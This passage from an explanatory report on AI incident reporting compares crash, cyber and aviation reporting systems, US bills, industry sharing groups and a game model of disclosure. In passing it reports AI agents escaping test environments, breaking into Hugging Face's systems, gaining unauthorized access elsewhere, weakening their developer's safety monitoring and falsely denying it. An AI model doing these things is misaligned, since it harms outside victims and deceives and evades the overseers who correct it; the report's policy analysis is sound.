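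NHTSA's first release of data, in June 2022, covered about ten months. Companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 involving driverless systems, 62 of them from Waymo. The agency warned against using these figures to rank the companies. Tesla had far more cars with driver assistance than most of its competitors, and its cars send crash data to the company automatically, so it learned of crashes that another manufacturer might miss. The order does not require companies to report mileage, so crash rates can't be calculated from the reports alone.

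A rival or an insurer can download the reports, but a company may ask NHTSA to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the crash narrative. Engineers at another company would want exactly these fields. Tesla has routinely withheld its narratives, while Waymo's have mostly been public. The Washington Post sued the agency for the missing details, and in May 2025 Tesla urged the court to keep them secret, arguing that competitors could use them to judge how well each version of its software worked. Tesla is probably right, but the same information would help those competitors avoid Tesla's mistakes.

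The reports have led to repairs. NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo in May 2024, partly because of crashes the company had reported under the order, including collisions with gates and chains. In 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles. However, companies have not always reported on time. In August 2025 the agency began examining why Tesla had submitted some reports months late.

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash instead of one. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash only because a vehicle was towed, and they can leave out minor driverless crashes with damage below $1,000. The agency wanted to remove requirements that yielded little safety information. Comparisons of figures from before and after that month need to account for the new thresholds, because a drop in reported crashes may reflect the rule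 change rather than safer cars.

### Cyber incidents at listed companies

A company whose shares trade on a US exchange must also tell its investors about any material cybersecurity incident, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. Under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in July 2023, the company must disclose the incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The filing describes the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company, but can leave out technical details that would hinder the response. The US attorney general can authorize a delay if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

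These filings are public, so rivals and insurers can read them the same day. But they are a poor source on AI failures, because the rule concerns harm to the listed company's own systems and data. If a listed developer's agent broke into someone else's network, the developer might have nothing to disclose under this rule. The victim might have to file, but only if it was also listed and the loss was material to it. In July, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face was a listed company.

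### The federal bill

No federal statute requires AI developers as such to report incidents. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the main proposal for such a requirement in July 2026 as one part of a larger draft called the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The proposal had not become law by early December.

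The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adopts California's four categories with a few deletions that change them substantially. Developers would have to report unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control, whether or not anyone was injured. The July attack would very likely have qualified, and the May escape might have. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that it had never lost control of an agent it could switch off.

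Developers would have 72 hours to report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary could add items to the form by regulation, in principle including the number of test runs or the cost of the incident. Both large and smaller frontier developers would face a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and could then sue over violations. Starting in 2028, rivals and insurers would get an anonymized annual summary, like the one they get from California.

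In exchange, the bill would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which describes these limits, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State laws that apply to everyone would stay in force, so a suit like the one California brought in November could probably still go ahead.

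*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, points out that nothing ties this preemption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the federal reporting requirement, the ban on state requirements could remain, and nobody would receive reports. The essay argues that one added sentence would fix this. The timetable poses a similar problem. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a reporting channel, so if the preemption took effect immediately, developers could owe reports to no one for months.

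California and New York already have a less drastic way to avoid duplication. Each can designate a federal rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows that rule then satisfies the state's. New York would still get a copy of each report.

### The case for compulsion and the objections

California's legislators justified SB 53 by saying that voluntary disclosure had been inconsistent, with some developers telling the public much less than others. Mandatory reporting also removes some of the disadvantage of being the only firm to admit a failure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) adds that reports of harm can show an agency that it already has the power to deal with a problem, or show legislators where no agency has that power. The July attack showed California's legislators such a gap, although the state learned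 of the attack without a report.

The burden of reporting depends mostly on how many different reports a firm has to write. California's four required items are not onerous on their own. But by 2028 a single serious incident might require reports to California, New York, two offices in Illinois and the EU, with different deadlines and somewhat different definitions, while the same staff are trying to contain it. This is a good argument for a single federal form, or for states accepting each other's forms, but a much weaker one against requiring reports.

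Over-reporting is a more serious worry, because a firm risks a fine for staying silent and usually risks none for reporting too much. After the SEC added an item for material cyber incidents to Form 8-K, several companies used it for incidents that they had not found to be material. In May 2024 a senior SEC official, Erik Gerding, encouraged companies to disclose such incidents under a different item of the form, so that investors could tell which ones were material. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar difficulty inside AI companies, where people already have to sort through large volumes of automated alerts. A fine that grows by up to $1 million a day, combined with an undefined trigger such as "loss of control", would also push firms to over-report.

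For the most advanced developers, though, the number of reports looks manageable. Anthropic found only three intrusions when it searched its test records, and even the 80 incidents that California's attorney general mentioned are far fewer than the 522 crashes reported to NHTSA in its first ten months of collecting reports. A trigger as concrete as an airbag deployment, such as an agent gaining access to a system its operator had no permission to enter, would limit the number of reports and reduce disputes over what must be reported.

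A firm can also report defensively, filing a report that meets the legal minimum but conceals what matters. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian in San Francisco into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty, and another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of submitting a false report.

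Longer forms and compulsory follow-up reports, like those in the European Code, make this kind of omission harder. But they do not give firms a reason to be candid, which is why some industries protect those who report. Reports also need to be checked. The San Francisco crash had a victim, rescuers and video, so officials could check what Cruise told them. The victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so a regulator would have had only Anthropic's account.

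## Confidential voluntary reporting

A fine can make a company file a report, but it gives nobody a reason to include embarrassing details. Fifty years ago, the US aviation regulator instead promised not to punish people for most of the mistakes they reported, and it had the reports sent to an agency with no power over those people. Several proposals would copy this system for AI. The system has led to many repairs, but it relies on reports from a large number of people, and perhaps only six companies build the most advanced AI models.

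### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning other pilots.

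The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began operating in April 1976. Anyone can file a report, including flight attendants, mechanics, air traffic controllers and drone operators. Pilots sent about 69% of the 8,846 reports received in February 2026. People write about close calls, hazards and mistakes, often their own.

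The reports go to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that having NASA handle the raw reports would keep reporters anonymous to the regulator and bring in more information. The FAA funds the system, but NASA (2017) explained that it pays for the director itself to protect the system's independence. The analysts are retired controllers and mechanics and active or retired pilots. NASA does not let them hold ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

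NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. The reporter fills in a form. A strip at the top holds the person's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the form within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA forwards it to the authorities with the name attached. If it describes a pressing hazard, NASA sends an alert, without identifying details, to an organization that can fix the problem.
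3. Analysts combine reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. They may phone the reporter with questions.
4. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as a dated receipt and keeps no copy. It deletes everything that could identify the people involved and destroys the original report.
5. The de-identified report enters a public database. Fewer than 20% of reports get this far, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

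The system is confidential rather than fully anonymous because NASA needs to know who the reporter is for long enough to phone them in the third step and ask what happened and why.

A reporter gets two protections. One is a use limit: the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action. But the FAA may hear about the same mistake from someone else, such as a controller. It can then still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

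- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is the proof. A pilot who has made a mistake therefore has a selfish reason to report it quickly.

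Excluding accidents and crimes would matter for AI. Under the same rules, an employee could have safely reported the escape of OpenAI's agent in May 2026, when apparently nobody was harmed, but a report of the July intrusion at Hugging Face might have gone straight to the Justice Department.

### What the reports have changed

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, and NASA had sent more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. It also publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons from reports, searches the database on request, and does quick analyses for government agencies.

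NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, so the best evidence that the reports have an effect is a reply from an organization that can fix it. The briefing includes three replies from 2023. Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake the pavement it marked for an area in use. An FAA office found that two charts disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern and arranged to have the error corrected. Another airport concluded that a controller had given a crew wrong instructions, and worked with its controllers on accuracy. NASA chose these examples, but they are specific and can be checked. NASA also credits the reports with considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from nonessential activities during critical parts of a flight.

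NASA calls the number of accidents the system has prevented "unknowable", and it cannot be estimated from the reports. The FAA warns that NASA does not investigate most reports, that many events go unreported, and that even senior pilots misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence. It advises against using the data for trends in general. The 11% rise in reports between 2022 and 2023 does not by itself show that flying became more dangerous.

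Good reports also achieve little if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the FAA had "multiple opportunities to identify the risk", according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*. *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the board's findings on the cause included the FAA's failure to review data and to act on recommendations to move helicopters away from the airport. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that investigators had met numerous people who were afraid to talk to them, even after almost 49 years of protected reporting.

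### How competing airlines pool flight data

The ASRS collects accounts from individuals, while a second program, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), collects data from competing companies. The FAA and the industry launched ASIAS in October 2007. Airlines contribute recorded flight data and safety reports from their staff.

The airlines share this material through agreements with a research center at the MITRE Corporation, rather than directly with the regulator. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) described the center as a trusted intermediary between the airlines and the FAA. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the de-identified data in the early design stayed on separate private servers, and MITRE's analysts ran queries across all of them. Each airline receives a comparison of its performance with an industry norm. It might learn that its aircraft trigger more terrain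 warnings than most, but not which rival triggers the fewest.

Seven airlines joined ASIAS in 2007, and more than 220 operators now take part, including operators of helicopters and private aircraft. ASIAS reports over 150 studies, which led the industry to adopt 24 safety measures voluntarily. One of its better-documented results is in Denver, where aircraft landing on parallel runways were setting off collision warnings. In 2022, after a decade of work on the problem, the airport adopted a new approach path that was supported by ASIAS data and angled three degrees away from the neighboring one.

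Claims that the ASIAS data pool lowered accident rates are weaker. *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* attributes the US safety record "in large part" to ASIAS, but McCollum wrote it for MITRE, which runs the analysis. The most impressive figure in the program's history is an 83% fall in the rate of fatal commercial accidents. An industry and government safety team reported that fall in 2007, the year ASIAS began, so the data pool cannot have caused it.

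### Nine industries compared

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They selected these from 22 industries because their systems were public, well documented, open to at least two kinds of reporter and not mainly for emergencies. The table applies the seven dimensions of their comparison to the ASRS and to California's AI law.

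| Dimension | ASRS | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Individuals to NASA | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and security |
| How close to harm | Hazards and near misses; no protection for accidents | Mostly events that caused harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Compulsory |
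| Anonymity | Confidential | Confidential |
| What follows | Alerts, newsletter, public database | Annual anonymized summary; possible fines for large developers that break the law |

The study favored industries with established systems, so it is more useful for learning how such systems usually work than for judging whether they make an industry safer. Wei and Heim did not attempt a cost-benefit analysis.

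Wei and Heim found that regulators usually receive compulsory reports, while agencies without enforcement powers usually run the systems meant for learning. Few systems serve both enforcement and learning, because a company that expects a fine will not volunteer much. A regulator may also prefer not to receive reports that make it look bad. This mattered in the Washington collision, where some of the most important warnings concerned the FAA's own decisions. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both goals may need two systems.

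Reporting to an enforcer can still work. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, state laws that made companies report data breaches to attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. But some of those laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Wei and Heim conclude that the threshold for compulsory reporting has to be clear enough to prevent such evasion and high enough that the recipient is not overwhelmed with reports.

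Most near misses fall below those thresholds, so voluntary systems have to collect them. Wei and Heim found a consensus that people should not face punishment for reporting their own near misses. They also warned that such a system needs a clear definition of a near miss. The FAA lacked one in early 2026, when Homendy was still urging it to adopt a simple definition of a close call.

Aviation's success has been hard to copy. NASA also runs a confidential system for US railroads, modeled on the ASRS, but only 23 of about 800 railroads had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Having a neutral organization receive the reports was evidently not enough to secure the railroads' participation. According to NASA's own *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, a voluntary system's success depends on the cooperation of the community that will use it.

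### Proposals for AI

Most American proposals would put an AI version at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards but does not regulate AI companies. Two bills from 2024 would have had NIST set up or explore voluntary reporting. The same year, staff of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a voluntary national reporting hub in a memo for the Federation of American Scientists.

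Proposals from 2026 would add compulsory reporting for the most severe incidents. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a NIST database with two tracks. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily, in exchange for confidentiality and a safe harbor from enforcement, but would have to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Trout and colleagues, a group that includes insurers and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, also want an anonymized voluntary database at NIST and compulsory disclosure of severe incidents.

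Trout and colleagues and CSIS differ on who would read the compulsory reports. Trout and colleagues follow the SEC's rule on cyber incidents, under which companies file public disclosures. CSIS wants a statute to shield the reports from lawsuits and public records requests. An insurer would learn more from public reports, at least about incidents a company could not hide, but companies would probably report more frankly under the CSIS proposal.

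CSIS argues that nearly everyone agrees on the need for an incident database, citing the insurance coalition, two academic critics of insurers, a European think tank and the Illinois legislature. But they disagree about whether data collection should be voluntary or confidential. The academics want regulators to mandate it, the European think tank proposes a public registry, and the Illinois law requires reports from frontier developers.

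Three of CSIS's other arguments also need qualifying:

- It expects the voluntary track to give insurers data on how often losses occur. The FAA's warning about trends applies here, because voluntary reports, like the public databases, lack a denominator. They could tell an underwriter which failures to ask about, but not what premium to charge.
- It holds that the voluntary track needs no legislation. NIST could open a database on its own, but it has no power to stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from using what a company admits.
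- It considers AI incidents safer to publish than software flaws, because an invented medical code gives attackers nothing to use. That is true of many business errors. It is not true of the July attack, which relied on unknown software flaws.

NIST had not built the database when CSIS published its proposal in the summer of 2026. The public incident databases accept voluntary reports but publish them. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society rather than developers. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI providers to give users a way to report problems, but those reports go to the provider.

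### Pilots and AI developers

Several conditions that helped aviation are missing from AI, or only partly present.

The FAA could offer pilots a good bargain because the penalties it waived were its own. An AI developer has to worry about state attorneys general, federal agencies, European regulators and private plaintiffs, and no single agency can make promises for all of them. Congress could protect reports from some of them, but a US statute would not bind a European regulator.

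A developer that reports a problem might lose customers, unlike a pilot who reports a confusing chart, and Wei and Heim think that competition may discourage voluntary reporting in AI. They note that developers have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data, which others may need in order to learn from a failure. Airlines also compete and still pool data, but some of the FAA's voluntary programs rely on labor unions as partners, and AI companies have almost no unions.

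Pilots at different airlines also use the same runways and charts, so one correction protects everybody. AI models are private and differ from one another, which makes sharing somewhat less useful, but developers can still learn from each other's incidents. They may use the same outside software, and OpenAI's announcement helped Anthropic find intrusions that had different technical causes.

The hardest problem is that so few companies could have sent a given report. A pilot who reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System is one of hundreds of thousands of possible senders, but perhaps six companies develop frontier models. Suppose that three of the six run security tests with hundreds of agents at once, that two hire an outside contractor to set up their tests, and that only one does both. An anonymous report then arrives: "Several hundred agents reached the internet through a connection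 our contractor had left open." Anyone who knows how the companies run their tests could identify the sender by combining the two details. The database's staff could delete the mention of the contractor, but then the other company that hires one would not know to check its contractor's settings.

Even common details can identify a developer, though they would not identify a pilot. Suppose a report contains two unrelated details, each true of a third of all possible senders. Among 100,000 pilots, about 11,000 would fit both. If the sender is a developer and there are five others, the expected number of others that fit both is 5 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.6, and the chance that none does is (8/9)⁵, or 55%. A third detail, such as the month, would usually be enough to identify the company.

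Some fields in a report identify the sender. Until 1995, NASA removed the make and model of the aircraft from its database. It could later include them because many airlines and private pilots may fly the same model. An AI model normally has one developer, so naming the model in a report also identifies the company, but leaving it out makes the report less useful to engineers.

### Ways to protect the sender

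A database could hold reports back until they no longer pointed to one company. After six months, more developers might be running tests with hundreds of agents, and fewer journalists would be trying to identify the company. But only six weeks separated the near miss at Dulles from the crash, so a warning delayed by six months would have come too late. AI also changes quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so after six months agents would be handling tasks nearly three times as long. NASA's practice suggests a compromise in which the recipient immediately tells a software maker about a flaw, without saying who found it, and publishes the report later.

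Aggregation works better for numbers than for written accounts of incidents. If the six developers each gave an intermediary their count of escapes and their count of test runs, the intermediary could publish one combined rate. An insurer could use that rate, and no developer could work out a particular rival's figures from the total alone. But aggregation protects six developers less than it protects 220 aircraft operators. If a seventh developer joined, the change in the totals could expose its numbers, and if one company had nearly all the escapes, people would guess which. Engineers also couldn't learn what to fix from a combined rate.

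The intermediary could instead publish the remedy without the incident. Advice to check whether a testing contractor has left an internet connection open reveals much less than an account of how several hundred agents used one. A brief pointer can be enough, as Anthropic's search showed. But someone would have to judge whether the advice was sound, and the other developers would have to take it on trust.

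Individual employees could also report, as pilots do. Large developers have thousands of employees, some of whom know things their leaders do not, like the OpenAI team that saw an agent reach the internet in May. But de-identification would have to hide both the employee and the company. If the database revealed the company, the company might work out which of the few people who saw the event had reported it. Pilots also report partly to avoid having their licenses suspended. AI engineers have no license to lose, and reporting may put their jobs at risk. NASA does not regard the ASRS as a whistleblower channel, but a system for AI employees would have to be closer to one.

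Deployers are much easier to keep anonymous than frontier developers. A report that an agent approved a fraudulent invoice could come from any of thousands of firms, even if it names the model, because so many firms use the same few models. Deployers also see many of the everyday losses that insurers ask about. A NIST database would therefore probably work better for them than for the six frontier developers. Those six could hide incidents from the public more easily than from one another, so a closed group whose members know who is speaking may suit them better than an anonymous database.

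## What rival developers share, and why they hold back

The leading American developers already have a closed group, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry nonprofit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to share safety information with one another. They appear to use it mostly to share information about attack methods and outside threats. There is much less evidence that they tell one another about their own failures.

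### The Forum's agreement

The agreement covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.
- *Threats* are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work.
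- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use information they receive from one another only for the nine purposes listed in its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). These include testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents, but not pricing insurance, so a member probably could not pass a rival's information to its own insurer.

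By February 2026 the members had exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, meaning questions about biology or cybersecurity that either a student or an attacker might ask. The Forum says the exchange led to concrete improvements at member firms, but in its updates it doesn't say how many items were shared, describe a particular fix or say whether every member contributes. The full agreement is not public either, as a commenter noted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot check whether or how the Forum enforces it.

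The July attack would fit the categories only in part. The agents' hacking skill was a capability of concern. But OpenAI also lost track of its own warning in late May, and that failure would not fit, because a breakdown inside a company is not a vulnerability in a model, a threat to a model, or a capability. OpenAI's leaders could not have passed the warning on to Anthropic anyway, because it had not reached them.

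### Copying models through their outputs

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the trained model acquires much of the other's ability at lower cost. Developers routinely distill their own models. The Forum's members object to *adversarial* distillation, in which an outsider distills a developer's model on a large scale and in breach of its terms of service. The copy acquires the original's abilities but not its safeguards, as the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*).

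Early in 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published evidence of such copying by Chinese companies. In April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three were sharing information through the Forum to detect the copying. Each developer sees only the requests that reach its own servers, so it may miss a copier who spreads the work over many accounts and several companies. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that developers compare account details, network addresses, patterns of behavior and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies can compare hashes to check whether they received the same prompt without revealing it to each other.

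The cooperation had not gone far by the summer. Meserole testified that the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which quotes this testimony, treats fear of antitrust law as a central reason developers do not cooperate more. Its writers have a stake in that view because they helped to develop the legislation they recommend. But Meserole was describing his own members' conduct, and the Forum does not lobby.

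### Joint tests, talks and the White House accord

OpenAI and Anthropic have also run their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August 2025. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. Such testing has an advantage over incident sharing, because each company looks for its rival's failures and neither has to report its own. But the exercise covered only public models, so it would not have revealed what OpenAI's agents were doing inside the company's own test environment.

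In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, announced that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The same day, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an antitrust exemption, NDTV Profit reported. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the three companies had discussed creating an industry standards body. Such a body could write rules for testing without handling incident reports, and none of the companies has announced that the body would handle them.

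Two weeks later the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name follows an order by President Trump that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence". The signatories promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that they also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, as private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

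On December 3, officials met the companies and gave them until December 31 to have an internal team and an external auditor, and until January 31, 2027, to have minimum standards for their controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Under the accord, the internal team and the auditor should report failures to the company's board. The accord does not require anyone to tell the other five signatories, although companies could do so at the regular meetings.

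### Who is outside

SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, does not belong to the Forum, and neither do any startups or smaller developers. Some of these companies belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia and 36 others launched in July to build and share open-source security tools. Raj lists the founders in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord | Founder of the Open Secure AI Alliance |
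|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| SpaceX | No | Yes | Yes |

No company is in all three groups, and no Chinese developer is in any of them. Hugging Face, the victim in July, was not a member of the group where OpenAI could have shared a confidential warning. The Forum plans to try sharing information with nonmembers, beginning with other frontier developers. That first step would include more developers, but not the companies whose systems their models might break into.

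### What developers publish

Outsiders can read what a developer chooses to publish. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A few days later it described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported. Anthropic found three cases of unauthorized access in July and has since added a fourth. Meta disclosed a testing incident in August.

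These posts are the best public evidence that developers will describe their own failures without a law requiring it. They also reach SpaceX, Hugging Face and everyone else the Forum leaves out. But they come late, so a developer whose agents were behaving the same way in June learned little from a case OpenAI published in October, except that it should search its old records.

### An ISAC for AI

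Other industries share information about threats through information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs. A company that notices a new attack sends the details to its industry's center. The center's staff check the details, remove the company's name if necessary, and warn the other members. A 1998 presidential directive encouraged the first centers, and industries such as banking, water and healthcare now have them. Members mostly share information about attacks on themselves.

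In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber office. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first such center for a technology instead of an industry, because AI threats affect every industry. AI companies could use it to exchange threat information and brief the government, which could then warn others.

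The IT-ISAC, the body that represents technology companies, responded with *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, which makes the argument stated in its title. Meserole made a similar case to Congress, arguing that building on trusted relationships is faster than starting new institutions. The IT-ISAC and Meserole's organization already run such channels, so both had an interest in the answer, but duplication was a reasonable worry and the government shared it.

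In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), described the plan for an AI information-sharing center as "a pre-decisional memo" and knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials were still weighing how to divide leadership between government and industry. There was no public sign of a launch by early December, more than sixteen months after the Action Plan. CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, was also missing from the AI task force that the president announced in October, according to Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026). Experts told Geller that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators.

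### The cybersecurity clearinghouse

The government moved faster on software flaws. The June 2, 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the National Security Agency, CISA and volunteers from industry. The White House launched it on July 14 as Gold Eagle.

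AI models now find software flaws faster than people can repair them, and several companies may spend time on the same flaw. The clearinghouse collects reports of flaws, checks that they are real, removes duplicates and decides which are most urgent. It then passes them to the software's maker through an existing disclosure platform and helps to distribute the repair. It cannot order a company to fix anything. At the launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, though they expected some help in deciding what to repair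 first.

The Gold Eagle clearinghouse does not replace incident reporting, and Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to keep using the existing channels for that. OpenAI could have sent Gold Eagle the flaws that its agents found in JFrog's software, but an account of how the agents came to use those flaws against Hugging Face would belong in an incident report. The clearinghouse is probably easier to run than an incident exchange, because a company that reports a flaw in somebody else's product admits nothing about its own.

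### A game between two developers

Even a well-designed exchange has to overcome developers' incentive to learn from others' failures without disclosing their own. Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a failure that the other could learn from. Describing a failure lowers the sender's result by 3, through legal risk, staff time and help to a competitor, and raises the receiver's by 5. Each cell below gives A's result first and B's second.

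| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| **A stays silent** | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

If B shares, A gets 2 by sharing too and 5 by staying silent. If B stays silent, A loses 3 by sharing and gets 0 by staying silent. So A does better by staying silent whatever B does, and the same is true of B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both stay silent and get 0 when they could have shared and got 2 each.

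Suppose that 2 of the 3 units of cost are legal risk, and that a statute removes that risk entirely. Mutual sharing becomes more attractive, because each developer now gets 4. But if B shares, A still gets 5 by staying silent, and if B stays silent, A loses 1 by sharing. Legal protection cannot end free-riding in this game as long as sharing has any cost.

An exchange could give nothing to developers that contribute nothing. A silent developer then gets 0 even if its rival shares. At the original cost of 3, A gains 2 by sharing if B also shares and loses 3 if B stays silent, so its choice depends on how likely B is to share. If *p* is that probability, A can expect 5*p* − 3 from sharing and should share only if *p* is above 60%. Legal protection is much more useful under this rule. With the cost lowered to 1, A can expect 5*p* − 1 and should share as soon as *p* is above 20%.

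An intermediary could reduce the risk further by holding A's report until B has sent one. But B would then have to wait for an urgent warning, and some developers will have nothing to report in a given month. Requiring everyone to contribute also encourages trivial reports. The aviation data pool ASIAS mostly avoids this problem because every airline produces flight data every day and has to supply its own to learn how it compares with the others.

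A duty to report can be enforced with a fine for staying silent. A developer that thinks only of money compares the 3 it would lose by reporting with the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the fine is 20 and the chance is one in ten, silence costs 2 on average, so the developer stays silent. If the chance is one in five, silence costs 4 on average, so the developer reports. The chance of being caught may be low for the incidents that matter here, since the two victims whom Anthropic reached had noticed nothing.

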